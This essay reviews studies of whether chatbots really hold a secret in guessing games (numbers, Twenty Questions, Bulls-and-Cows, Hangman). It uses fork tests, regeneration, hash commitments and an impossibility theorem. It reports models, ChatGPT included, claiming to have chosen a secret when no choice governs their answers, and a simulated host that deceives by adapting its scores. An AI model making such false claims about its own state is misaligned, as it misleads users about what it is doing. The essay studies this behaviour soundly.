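GPT-4o's score of 1.085 for numbers from 1 to 10 looks like a coincidence, because an honest player scores 1 for any range and GPT-4o does not. The August version scored 2.025 for numbers from 1 to 9 and 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, so it confirmed each of the three numbers 73% of the time on average. For numbers from 1 to 2, it denied both in every trial. Its score was 0.08 with 20 numbers and 0 with 30. Apart from 1 to 10, only the range from 1 to 7 gave a score close to 1.

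### The pull towards 7

When models did answer "Yes" in the 1-to-10 game, the number was usually 7. In longer ranges, GPT-4o favoured numbers ending in 7, such as 17 and 37.

People have the same preference. The psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. When they pooled their results with three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people had chosen 7. They suggested that people want an answer that looks spontaneous, which leaves only 7. The numbers 0 and 1 are too close to the end of the range, 5 is the traditional midpoint, 2, 4, 6 and 8 belong to one familiar series, and 3, 6 and 9 belong to another.

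In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) reviews this work and measures the preference in models with public weights. Ansari calculated the probability that each model would name each number when asked for a random one, rather than sampling answers. For numbers from 1 to 10, 7 was the most likely answer in 28 of 33 tests of instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. For 1 to 30, models had different favourites, some of them extremely strong. Before instruction tuning, Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of about 3%, roughly what a uniform choice would give. Afterwards, the probability was above 99.9% when Ansari started the model's reply with "Answer:".

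For a model like this, the request and the weights practically settle which number it will name. They could also settle which number it has in mind during a guessing game, which would be a context-fixed choice. One of Huang and colleagues' results seems to fit this. When they lowered the temperature to 0.1, GPT-4o said "Yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials, to 6 in 8.5%, and almost never to anything else. Huang and colleagues conclude that models cannot think of a number without cues in the text, but they do not consider the possibility of a context-fixed choice.

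However, a low temperature exaggerates small preferences. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, then

logit P(yes at temperature T) = logit P(yes at temperature 1) / T,

where logit is the same function as in Smolin and Wilder's formula. An 89.5% chance at temperature 0.1 has a logit of about 2.14. At temperature 1, the logit would be 0.214, which is a chance of only 55%. The same calculation turns the 8.5% for 6 into 44%. These two chances add up to 0.99, which would account for most of the 1.085 that GPT-4o scored at temperature 1.

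At its normal setting, GPT-4o was probably close to undecided about both 6 and 7. If one copy of the game were asked about 6 and another about 7, both would answer "Yes" about a quarter of the time, assuming independent draws. A model with 7 firmly in mind would nearly always answer "Yes" to 7 and "No" to 6. The calculation is rough, partly because rounding errors matter most when two answers are almost tied. Ansari ran the same models on two machines that used different number formats, always taking the most likely token. The favourite number changed in 8 of 125 comparisons.

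At temperature 0, GPT-4o would presumably confirm 7 and deny the other nine numbers, as a player with 7 in mind would. But it might do so only because 7 is a plausible guess whenever someone mentions it. Questions that don't name the number, such as "Is it odd?" or "Is it more than 8?", would help show whether a 7 was determining its answers.

Some evidence suggests that a model can begin choosing between two numbers before it writes any digits. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026; a different Huang) asked Qwen3-4B to name a number between 1 and 30. On one prompt it answered 17, but when they increased a single activation just before the answer, it wrote 15. Both answers start with the token "1", and the researchers stopped intervening before the model processed that token, so the change must have left something behind that later affected the second digit. Huang and Liu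 traced part of the effect through the stored keys and values from the position they had edited.

A context-fixed choice in a guessing game would similarly need an earlier internal state to influence a later answer. But Qwen3-4B was about to state its number and did not have to withhold it through a series of questions. The result also depended on the prompt's wording. On another prompt, the same edit changed the probabilities, but the answer remained 17.

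### What the scripted "Got it!" does to the test

Huang and colleagues wrote "Got it!" themselves, which has the advantage of making the text before the question identical in all 2,000 trials. Differences between the answers can therefore only come from the question, the random draw or small hardware effects.

The scripted reply also makes a run-specific choice impossible, because it has no hidden reasoning in which the model might have written a number. The model could only have a context-fixed commitment, which would produce a chance near 1 for one number and near 0 for the other nine. For this experiment, that pattern is a better standard than the sum, because a model whose chances add up to exactly 1 but are spread over several numbers has not committed to any of them.

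The script particularly affects the five reasoning models: o1-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. If they had written their own replies, they might have first picked a number in their hidden reasoning, although at the time that reasoning was usually deleted before the next question. In the experiment, they could reason only after the question arrived, which was too late for a number chosen then to make "Got it!" true.

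The researchers wrote the line in which the model claims to have a number, so the experiment does not show that a model would make that claim falsely on its own. But in all five of Kocakir and Ugurdag's voice games, ChatGPT itself said that it had picked a number.

### Comparing an imagined object until the answers conflict

A game with ten numbers ends quickly, so to test models for longer, Huang and colleagues asked them to think of an object and then answer questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. They used 60 objects, ranked by volume, length, weight, density and hardness. Each question used a random property, object and direction of comparison. A game ended after 250 questions or at the first contradiction, such as answers that made the object both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

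GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 of its games, and GPT-4o did so in 173 of 200. GPT-4o mini averaged 41.43 steps and GPT-4o averaged 74.55. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the models handle long texts. A person who is thinking of a guitar can answer a question about an elephant by comparing the two, without remembering the earlier questions. A player with no object in mind has to make each answer fit all the previous ones, which gets harder as the game goes on.

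Their control experiment weakens this explanation. They told GPT-4o in every question which object it was thinking of, so it no longer had to imagine or remember one. It still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 games (79%), compared with 86.5% when it had to supply its own object. When they also gave it the correct order of the comparison objects, the rate fell to 72.5%. Giving it only the correct order did not help, and it contradicted itself in 97% of games.

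Most of the contradictions therefore cannot be due to the lack of an object. Some of the questions, such as whether a guitar is denser than ice or harder than a rubber eraser, are difficult even when the object is known. A person with a guitar in mind might also give conflicting answers to 250 such questions. The small improvement from naming the object is consistent with Huang and colleagues' view, but a test that a model usually fails even when it knows the object is a poor way to find out whether it has one in mind.

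With fewer questions, models can do much better. In *Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game*, Hoza (2025) asked four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, to keep a hidden number and the result of some arithmetic on it while answering up to 11 yes-or-no questions. Over tens of thousands of trials, performance never suddenly collapsed, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best. But Hoza counted a trial as correct if the number and result the model revealed at the end fitted its earlier answers. A model can do this by rereading its answers and finding a number that fits, so the study does not conflict with the finding that GPT-4o had no number at the start.

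### A number trick that checks itself

Huang and colleagues' third test adapts a card trick. The tester asks the model to think of four numbers and rearrange them without writing them down. If the model follows the procedure, two particular numbers will match at the end, so the tester can check the result without knowing which numbers the model chose.

Suppose a player thinks of 3, 8, 5 and 2. The trick could go as follows:

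1. Repeat the four numbers: 3 8 5 2 3 8 5 2.
2. Move the first number to the end: 8 5 2 3 8 5 2 3.
3. Put the first three numbers somewhere in the middle: 3 8 8 5 2 5 2 3.
4. Set the first number, 3, aside: 8 8 5 2 5 2 3.
5. Put the first number somewhere in the middle: 8 5 8 2 5 2 3.
6. Throw away the first two: 8 2 5 2 3.
7. Move the first number to the end, seven times: 5 2 3 8 2.
8. Remove the second number and move the first to the end, four times: 3.

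The last number left is the same as the one set aside. This works because numbers four places apart are equal after step 1, and step 2 does not change that. Step 3 moves the fourth number to the front and leaves the eighth, which is equal to it, at the end. The player sets aside the one at the front, and the remaining steps never throw away the other. The tester varies how many numbers the player moves or throws away, and adjusts the count in the last step to match.

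Each model did 150 trials of the trick and had to give both numbers at the end. Without written reasoning, most models almost never gave a matching pair. GPT-4o mini succeeded in none of its trials, the August version of GPT-4o in 2%, and DeepSeek-V3 in 2.7%. Llama 3.1 405B did best, at 26%. GPT-4.1 usually failed to finish because it objected that the numbers were missing. The conversation did not contain any numbers, though Huang and colleagues treat the objection as a mistake.

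Written reasoning made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 rose to 32% and GPT-4o to 20.7% when the researchers asked them to work step by step. Among the models trained to reason at length, o4-mini reached 36%, o1-mini 50%, QwQ 90%, o3-mini 96.7% and DeepSeek-R1 100%.

DeepSeek-R1 could get a perfect score here without having kept four numbers in mind. The script again supplied the model's replies during the trick, including "I've got 4 numbers", so the model could pick four numbers at the final question, write them down and follow all the instructions in the conversation. The trick tests whether the model can do the procedure, but it cannot show when the model chose the numbers. QwQ, for example, succeeded in 90% of these trials but said "Yes" only once in 2,000 questions about its number between 1 and 10.

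A model can also get a matching pair without following the procedure, by giving its favourite number twice. If it names 7 in half of its answers, two unrelated answers will both be 7 a quarter of the time. The number 7 made up 50 of o1-mini's 75 correct answers, 37 of o4-mini's 54 and 68 of o3-mini's 145. Huang and colleagues accept that some models may have relied on this preference instead of solving the task.

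### Newer models

The newest of the 17 models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, date from April 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later experiments have asked models to name their secret instead of confirming or denying one number at a time.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten random numbers between 0 and 99, labelled 0 to 9, and told them to choose one secretly. A second model then asked yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which label the model had selected. GPT-4o's reported choice changed at least once in every game and in 43% of turns overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed at every turn. Both ran at temperature 0, so the changes were not due to random sampling. The text so far determined which number the model would name, but the number changed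 as the text grew. The reported choices were therefore not hidden commitments, which would have to stay the same from one question to the next.

Luo and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen2.5 14B, to keep its reported choice steady. The share of turns on which that choice changed fell from 37% to 14%, but the model's answers to the yes-or-no questions still contradicted each other in every game. Even after training, the number it reported evidently did not determine its answers.

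*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports the closest repeat on 2026 models, using Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov showed each model ten numbered options, told it to choose one secretly and wrote its reply for it, "DONE". When later asked which option it had chosen, each model gave answers spread over all ten. In another version, the instructions named option 8 as the secret choice. The models then gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and the changes Luo and colleagues had observed almost disappeared. The models could therefore keep to a secret choice when the text contained one.

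Shkolnikov points out that every run had the same text at "DONE", which rules out a run-specific choice here too. A context-fixed choice should have made one option much more likely than the others, so the spread of answers is evidence against that as well. But the options were arbitrary values such as 80, 21 and 47, with no obvious favourite like 7, so the request did little to favour any one of them.

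## Twenty Questions and Bulls-and-Cows: playing consistently without having chosen

Before anyone ran these tests, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds predicted in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot would be unable to stick to one secret. Their example is Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with up to 20 yes-or-no questions.

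Suppose a user gives up and asks the chatbot what the object was. It names one that fits all its answers, say a guitar. The user then regenerates the reply, and the chatbot names a violin, which fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this could not happen if the chatbot had thought of an object at the start. In their view, it generates each answer, including the final object, to fit the earlier ones.

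### Many objects and many characters

At any point in the game, several objects fit the answers so far. Shanahan and colleagues say these objects are "in superposition", a term from quantum physics, where a particle can be in a combination of states until someone measures it. They use the term to mean a probability distribution over the objects. Each new answer rules out some objects, and at the reveal the model picks one of those that remain.

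Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the character a chatbot plays. A model learns from novels, screenplays, interviews and much other text, and the opening of a conversation usually fits many of the characters in that text. They therefore compare the chatbot to an improvising actor who discovers the character while playing it, rather than to one who has studied the part.

Shanahan and colleagues say that they use "superposition" to describe the chatbot's behaviour, and they take no position on whether the objects or characters are represented inside the model. They do not claim that the model has a whole list of objects in mind, although the word might suggest this.

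Their account also affects whether "I've thought of an object" is a lie. People say false things by mistake, to deceive, or by making things up without any particular intention. Shanahan and colleagues think only the last literally applies to a chatbot, since it has no beliefs or intentions of its own and says what its character would say. A philosopher who attributes beliefs based on behaviour would not accept that premise. But on either view, the claim is false if no object was determining the chatbot's answers.

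### What regenerating an answer can show

Regeneration gives the model the same text and draws a new random sample. If the text and the weights already determined that the object was a guitar, and the model reported this honestly, every regenerated reply would name a guitar. When the replies name different objects, at least some of them do not report a choice that the text had fixed.

The model may still have chosen an object earlier. It could have written "guitar" in hidden reasoning that the provider then deleted, and the reveals would vary because the model no longer had access to its choice. Identical reveals don't prove that the model made a choice either. At temperature 0 the reply should always be the same, and at higher temperatures a guitar may be the most obvious object that fits the answers.

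Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could easily avoid the problem by recording an object in a monologue hidden from the user, or by writing it in encoded form in the visible conversation. Either method puts the object into the text, where the model can use it again.

*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) describes a version of Twenty Questions for physics students. The model is told that it is thinking of a physical object, but not which one. After up to ten questions, the student can go back to an earlier question, regenerate the answer several times and continue from any of the answers.

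In one game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the object was man-made and relatively small, and the student eventually guessed that it was a lamp. The student then returned to the second question, "Is it relatively small?", and sampled 16 answers, of which 14 were "Yes" and two were "No". Continuing from a "No", the student learned that the object was not fixed in place, transported people and had four wheels, and this time it was a car.

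The 14-to-2 split is weak evidence on its own, because "relatively small" is vague and a person thinking of a lamp might hesitate too. The later answers are stronger evidence, because a player with a lamp in mind might call it large but would not go on to say that it carried people. So the model had not settled on a lamp before the second question, at least not in a way that determined its later answers. Teachers in Tufino's workshops often asked how the model decides which object to pick at the beginning, which assumes that it does pick one.

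People can play this way as well. Horgan's *Do Our Questions Create the World?* recounts, from an interview, a "surprise" version of Twenty Questions that the physicist John Wheeler used to describe. One person leaves the room so that the others can agree on a word, but they secretly decide not to. Each person who is asked a question thinks of a word only after hearing it, and chooses one that fits all the previous answers. As Wheeler put it, the word "wasn't in the room when I came in", although the guesser believed it was.

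### A player who cannot be caught

Wheeler's group could play the whole game without contradicting itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag use the number game Bulls-and-Cows to show that a player who answers consistently without having chosen a number can be impossible to distinguish from an honest one.

One player, the host, chooses a number that has five different digits and doesn't start with 0. The other player guesses, and the host says how many digits are correct and in the right place (marked +) and how many are in the number but in a different place (marked −). If the secret is 12345 and the guess is 12583, the score is +2−2. The 1 and 2 are in the right places, the 5 and 3 belong elsewhere, and the 8 is not in the number.

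There are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible secrets. The candidate set contains those compatible with every score so far. In simulated games with an honest host, its median size was 3,864 after one guess, 542 after two, 53.5 after three and 5 after four. After five guesses, typically only one candidate remained.

A host can also play without ever choosing a secret. For each guess, this host picks a random member of the candidate set, scores the guess as if that were the secret, and then discards that pick. Kocakir and Ugurdag call this a superposition host, after Shanahan and colleagues. It never contradicts itself, because at least one candidate always fits all the scores it has given.

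A player that hasn't chosen a secret can also produce games with exactly the same probabilities as those of an honest player who draws one at random. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 10, and the questions are "Is it more than 6?" and "Is it odd?" An honest player answers "Yes" to both if the number is 7 or 9, which has a probability of 2/10. A player without a number says "Yes" to the first question with probability 4/10, because four of the ten numbers are more than 6. Two of those four, 7 and 9, are odd, so it then says "Yes" to the second question with probability 2/4. The probability of both is 4/10 × 2/4 = 2/10.

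The same cancellation works in general. Let |C₀| be the number of possible secrets at the start, and |Cₜ| the number of candidates left after t answers. For a given series of guesses, the host without a secret gives a particular series of T answers with probability

|C₁|/|C₀| × |C₂|/|C₁| × … × |C_T|/|C_{T−1}| = |C_T|/|C₀|.

An honest host gives those answers if the secret is one of the |C_T| numbers that fit them, which also has probability |C_T|/|C₀|. If the host without a secret names a random remaining candidate when the guesser gives up, the revealed numbers have the same distribution for both hosts too. This holds for any guessing strategy, since the guesser sees only the answers.

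In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations, the honest host and the host without a secret each lasted 5.92 guesses on average over 300 games, with a standard deviation of 0.98. The guesser always chose a random member of the candidate set. The proof requires the honest host to choose every number equally often, but a host without a secret could also imitate someone who favours 7 by drawing some candidates more often than others.

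Consistent answers therefore cannot prove that a player has chosen a secret, however many games a tester watches. The tester has to do something that ordinary play does not allow, such as regenerating a score several times. An honest host would give the same score every time, while the host without a secret would often give different ones.

### Models that stay consistent while their secret changes

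Some benchmarks nevertheless score models only on consistency. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) includes a Twenty Questions task in which the model has to choose a secret word from a list of 80 to 100. The list shows which categories each word belongs to, such as "mammal", so the task doesn't require knowledge of the objects. A simulated user asks about these categories and eventually guesses the word. The model loses only if one of its answers contradicts the earlier ones.

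The simulated user tries to catch the model in a contradiction. When it asks about a category, it has a 10% chance of choosing one that earlier answers have ruled out and a 10% chance of choosing one that contains all the remaining words. When it guesses the word, it has a 15% chance of deliberately choosing one that the model has already excluded.

Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradictions in 95.5% of games, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 91.2% and the smaller Flash-Lite in 82.5%. Badola and colleagues present the task as a test of logical consistency, and the scores are good evidence of consistency. But a player who checked the list before each answer would score 100% without ever choosing a word, so the scores are not evidence that the models had chosen one.

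Game length is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o's games lasted 15.1 turns on average, compared with 6.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A game can be short because the model contradicted itself or because the user quickly narrowed the list to one word.

Luo and colleagues found that models kept changing the secret they named, and also checked whether the models' answers contradicted each other. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never contradicted themselves in the number game, according to the language model that judged the dialogues. GPT-4o was just as consistent when the secret was one of ten words, but the word it named changed at least once in every dialogue, and on 23% of turns overall.

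When DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned before answering in the number game, it contradicted itself in 29% of dialogues, down from 81%, but its reported secret changed on 54% of turns, up from 38%. Reasoning apparently helped it check its earlier answers but not keep to one number. Luo and colleagues could not set the temperature to 0 for some of the reasoning models, so random sampling may account for part of the increase in changes to the secret.

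### How soon a careless player contradicts itself

In Bulls-and-Cows, a host without a secret has to work out which numbers fit all the previous scores before giving each new one. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated what happens when it does this badly. Their worst host ignores the history altogether and gives a score that would be plausible if the current guess were the first. The share of its games in which no number fits the scores any more rises as follows:

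| Turns played | Games with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 6 | 98% |
| 7 | 100% |

Two or three plausible scores are almost no evidence that the host has a secret, because at first thousands of numbers remain and many scores are possible. By the fifth turn only a handful of candidates are left, and most scores contradict all of them.

Another simulated host takes account of the history on most turns and ignores it on the rest. When it takes account of the history on 95% of turns, 12% of its games still contain a contradiction. This rises to 24% of games at 90% and 41% at 80%. The risk builds up over a game because a later answer cannot repair a contradiction. At 95%, about a quarter of six-turn games would include at least one answer that ignores the history (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26), but fewer than half of those answers cause a contradiction, since a score can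 fit the history by luck.

A host without a secret can also choose its answers to beat the guesser. Kocakir and Ugurdag's adversarial host always gives the score that leaves the most possible secrets. It never contradicts itself, but its games last 8.37 guesses on average, 41% longer than an honest host's. Only two of its 300 games ended before the eighth guess. Someone who played it many times would notice that the games were too long, but after a single game the guesser could not rule out bad luck, because some honest games also last eight guesses.

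In this kind of cheating, the host deceives the player by claiming to have chosen a number beforehand. Every score is true of some number, and the usual idea of lying about a secret does not fit because there is no secret.

### Five games against ChatGPT

On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows in Turkish against ChatGPT's voice mode. A web page read each guess aloud, and the experimenter typed in ChatGPT's score. The page then worked out which numbers were consistent with all the scores so far and picked one at random as the next guess. Until the first contradiction, ChatGPT could therefore always answer "+5", meaning that the guess was right, and still be consistent with its earlier scores.

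ChatGPT never gave it. In all five games its scores became contradictory, between the fourth and the seventh turn.

| Game | First contradiction | Candidates left before it | ChatGPT's score | Scores that would have fitted | Number ChatGPT named at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn 4 | 3 | +1−3 | +5, +2−3, +1−2 | 12450, which contradicts all 8 of its scores |
| 2 | Turn 5 | 2 | +1−2 | +5, +3−2 | 46780, which contradicts 5 of 6 |
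| 3 | Turn 5 | 30 | +1−3 | Ten scores, including +5 | 63751, which contradicts 4 of 5 |
| 4 | Turn 7 | 1 | +2 | +5 | 34785, which contradicts 5 of 7 |
| 5 | Turn 6 | 2 | +1−3 | +5, +1−4 | None, because it had "forgotten" |

In the fourth game, only 73685 fit the first six scores. When the page guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that two digits were correct. In the fifth, it gave the score +1−3 five times in a row, which suggests that it was repeating itself instead of scoring the guesses.

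Shanahan and colleagues expected a chatbot to reveal an object that fitted its previous answers, but none of the four numbers that ChatGPT named came close to fitting them. Kocakir and Ugurdag also compared the games with their simulated hosts. The best match was a host that takes account of the history on only about 30% of turns, though anything up to 60% was reasonably compatible with the results. A host that did so on 80% of turns would contradict itself in all five games only about 1.3% of the time.

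Five games show that this product often fails, but they are too few to measure how often. Kocakir and Ugurdag played them all on one day, in one language and on one account, and they call their reliability estimate an order of magnitude. The estimate also assumes that mistakes on different turns are independent, which is doubtful because the last game had five identical scores. A voice mode built for quick replies may also do worse than a text model that reasons first and keeps its reasoning.

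ChatGPT might have had a number and compared it badly with the guesses, since scoring means checking five digits and their positions, so contradictory scores alone do not show that it had no number. The experiment had no control game in which ChatGPT scored guesses against a number it was openly given. If it had made as many mistakes there, the contradictions would be weak evidence that it had no secret number. The final answers are somewhat better evidence that it had none. If 12450 had been the secret in the first game, all eight of ChatGPT's scores would have been wrong.

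### Proving that a number existed

Kocakir and Ugurdag propose having a server choose the number and score the guesses. This prevents contradictions, but the user must still trust the server not to change the number during the game. They therefore add a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope given to the user before the first guess.

The seal is a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of text into a string of fixed length. It is easy to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string or to find two texts that produce the same one. The game then goes as follows:

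1. The server draws a secret number s and a long random string ρ, called a salt.
2. It calculates h = SHA256(ρ‖s), where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means that the salt and the number are joined together. The user receives h.
3. The user guesses, the server scores each guess, and the model reads out the scores.
4. At the end, the server reveals s and ρ. The user's software calculates the hash again and checks that it matches h.

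The salt prevents the user from working out the number from h. Without it, the user could cheat by hashing all 27,216 possible numbers and seeing which one matched. The server cannot reveal a different number at the end, because the hash would not match.

In a voice game, the model would read out only the first few characters of h, and the app would show the rest. The user needs the full string because eight characters have only about 4.3 billion possible values (16⁸), so a dishonest server could search for a different number and salt that gave the same eight.

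A successful check proves that the number existed before the first guess. The user can then compare all the scores with it, which also rules out the adversarial host. But this proof is about the whole system, not the model, which neither chose the number nor had access to it. The check would also succeed if a text-to-speech program read out the scores in the model's place.

A provider could adapt the method to test a model's own choice. If the model wrote a number in its hidden reasoning, the software could publish a salted hash of it before the game began. Once the number was revealed, the user could check it against the hash and know the model had written it in advance. If the model had scored the guesses itself and every score fitted, that would be strong evidence that the number had determined the scores. The test would reveal nothing about a number the model had never written down.

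### From a missing number to "no one there"

A popular argument uses such games to support a much larger conclusion, that chatbots have no experiences. A chatbot that says "I have secretly chosen a number" seems to be describing its inner state, but it may then say that the number is above 50 in one copy of the conversation and below 50 in another. Its statement was therefore not a report of anything inside it, and it said this because people say such things in the text it learned from. The same could be true when it says that it is curious or frightened, so on this view a chatbot's descriptions of its experiences give us no reason to think that it has any.

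One reply is that people may also lose track of a number after a dozen questions, switch to an easier one, or give a confident but false account of what they were thinking, and nobody concludes that they are unconscious. Defenders of the argument can answer that people do this far less often. Most adults can keep a number between 1 and 100 in mind for a few minutes, whereas many models apparently fail from the first question.

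That difference may be due to memory, however. A model without hidden reasoning is like someone who reads in their diary that they picked a number yesterday, but not which one. That person could not play the game properly either, however rich their inner life. A model that kept its hidden reasoning could pass by writing the number there, and it would be odd if this alone made the model conscious.

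The games do support the more modest part of the argument, that a model's claim to have a thought in mind does not establish that it has one. They show that a model can say it has made a choice when no such choice is determining its answers. This is a reason to be more cautious about its other claims, although a claim about what is happening during the current reply does not depend on memory of an earlier turn.

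It does not follow from this that there is "no one there". The people in Wheeler's game were conscious throughout, and they also let the guesser believe they had chosen a word and gave consistent answers about a word that did not exist.

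## Hangman and a simulated patient: asking copies of one conversation

Wheeler could question his friends only once, and each answer limited what the next person could say. A tester can copy a chatbot's conversation and ask each copy a different question, so no answer influences another. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea and proved a theorem about the players they expected to fail it.

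In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and shows a blank for each letter. The other player guesses letters. The host fills in the blanks where a guessed letter occurs, and the guesser loses a life for each wrong guess.

### The impossibility theorem

Baldelli and colleagues define a class of tasks in which an assistant privately chooses a secret s from a set D and then answers every message by a fixed rule. If xₜ is the user's message in round t, yₜ is the reply, and Hₜ₋₁ is the visible conversation before that round, the rule is

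yₜ = R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

In Hangman, D is a dictionary, and R gives the positions of the guessed letter. A transcript-only player does not have s to work with. It draws each reply from probabilities π that depend only on the visible text:

yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

According to the theorem, no transcript-only player can guarantee both consistency and secrecy. A player is consistent if all its replies are the ones the rule demands for a single fixed secret. It preserves secrecy if at least one other secret also fits the conversation until the rules of the game single out the right one.

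A dictionary of two words, "planet" and "python", is enough to show the proof:

1. The host shows six blanks, and the user guesses P. Both words start with P and have no other P, so the host shows P _ _ _ _ _ whichever word is the secret.
2. Both words still fit, as secrecy requires.
3. The user guesses A. If the secret is "planet", the host must show P _ A _ _ _. If it is "python", the host must say that there is no A.
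4. The visible text is the same in both cases, so a transcript-only player has the same chance of giving each reply in both, say 60% for the first and 40% for the second.
5. Consistency requires a 100% chance of the first reply if the secret is "planet" and a 100% chance of the second if it is "python". One set of probabilities cannot meet both demands.

Randomness does not help, because the player would have to randomise differently in two situations it cannot tell apart. It could tell them apart if the visible text revealed the word, but then the word would not be secret.

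### Players that escape the theorem

The proof fails at step 5 for a player that always uses "planet". This player is transcript-only because it needs only the user's guess to answer. It preserves secrecy because "python" also fits after the guess of P. After the guess of A, it shows P _ A _ _ _, as it would in every game, so it is consistent. But "python" is never its secret, so it never has to give the second reply, which step 5 requires.

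The word can differ from game to game. A player could use "planet" if the user's opening message has an even number of letters and "python" if it has an odd number. The player can work out the word from the transcript whenever it needs to, and a user who doesn't know the rule cannot predict the word.

Baldelli and colleagues could object that their definition requires the assistant to choose a secret, and that a player who can only arrive at "planet" has not chosen. If choosing means that the player could have picked either word after the same text, the theorem is correct. But then it rules out only secrets that can differ between runs from the same text, and the assistant could still have a secret that the text determines.

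Kocakir and Ugurdag adapt the theorem to Bulls-and-Cows, where a host that always uses the same number escapes it in the same way.

By the definition of secrecy, a word is secret if the rules of the game leave other words possible. A word fixed by the context therefore counts as secret, even though someone with the weights could calculate it. Like Ben's number, the word could also vary between games if the model's first reply varied. For example, six blanks might lead the model to "planet" and five to "apple".

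### How the fork test works

Baldelli and colleagues tested four models with public weights: gpt-oss 20B and 120B from OpenAI, and Qwen3 32B and 235B. A simple program played Hangman against them, mostly guessing common letters. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, and the program played a trainee doctor who asked yes-or-no questions about symptoms.

After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation. They asked one copy to reveal the secret and asked each of the others about one candidate, with instructions to answer only "yes" or "no". The five candidates included the revealed secret and came from a word list or a medical dataset, filtered to fit the answers so far. If too few fit, a language model suggested more. Copying the conversation later would have left fewer candidates to ask about.

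Suppose the user has guessed P, S, R and D, and the board shows P _ _ _ _ _. The candidates are "planet", "python", "pencil", "pocket" and "puzzle", and the copy that has to reveal the word names "planet". The researchers sorted the results into five classes.

| Outcome | What happened | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | The word had already appeared in the visible conversation | There may be a definite word, but it is no longer secret |
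| Self-consistent | "Yes" to "planet" and "No" to the other four | The word was settled by the time of the fork, and the model reports it honestly |
| Over-confirmation | "Yes" to "planet" and also to "pencil" | The model agrees to words that fit, and no single word determines its answers |
| State substitution | "No" to "planet" and "Yes" to "pencil" | The model has no stable word, or at least one copy is lying |
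| All denial | "No" to all five | The model has no word and guesses "No", or it has one and denies it |

A model could give any of the three kinds of contradictory answer whether it never had a word or had one and lost it. The model probably wasn't lying, because nothing in these games rewarded lying, unlike in later fork tests that threaten the model.

The test is hard to pass by luck. To pass, a player must confirm the revealed word and deny the other four. A player that said "Yes" to each candidate independently with probability p would do this with probability p(1 − p)⁴, which is highest at p = 1/5, at about 8%. The random player that gave exactly one "Yes" in 39% of number games had an easier task, because its "Yes" could fall on any number.

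But a pass does not show that the model had a word from the start. If every copy picks "planet" because it is the most obvious word that fits P _ _ _ _ _, the model passes even if it had no word when it said it did. To check for an earlier choice, a tester would have to fork the same game at several points and see whether the word stayed the same, as Luo and colleagues did in their number game.

### Results with and without a place to write

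All four models reason before answering. In the plain version of the test, the researchers deleted this reasoning after every turn, which is close to what OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss in ordinary conversation.

They compared this with three ways of carrying information forward. The first used existing memory systems (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS), which stored material from the conversation and retrieved what seemed relevant. The second kept all the hidden reasoning. The third kept a short block of private notes and inserted it into the model's instructions at every turn. Either the model decided when to update the notes, or a separate call to the model updated them after each reply.

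The table shows the percentage of 50 games that were self-consistent for each combination. For the memory systems, it shows the lowest and highest of the four scores. The figures for private notes come from the version in which each update replaced the whole block.

| Task and model | Reasoning deleted | Retrieval memories | Reasoning kept | Notes when the model chooses | Notes after every turn |
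|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, gpt-oss 20B | 2 | 0–6 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| Hangman, gpt-oss 120B | 12 | 6–14 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 2–6 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 2–8 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, gpt-oss 20B | 2 | 0–4 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, gpt-oss 120B | 26 | 2–50 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 8–20 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 6–28 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

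In Hangman, the same weights scored between 2% and 12% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and between 82% and 98% when they kept it. The instructions also differed slightly, because they told the model when its earlier reasoning was available. Still, deleting the reasoning must have caused most of the failures, not an inability to stick to a word. Many current models keep their reasoning by default, so the low scores do not describe them.

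The memory systems failed because they stored the wrong things. In one Hangman game, Mem0 recorded that the user wanted to guess H, B and I and that the secret should be an existing English word, but not the word itself. The private notes from another game contained the word, "planet", along with its length, the letters guessed and the lives remaining.

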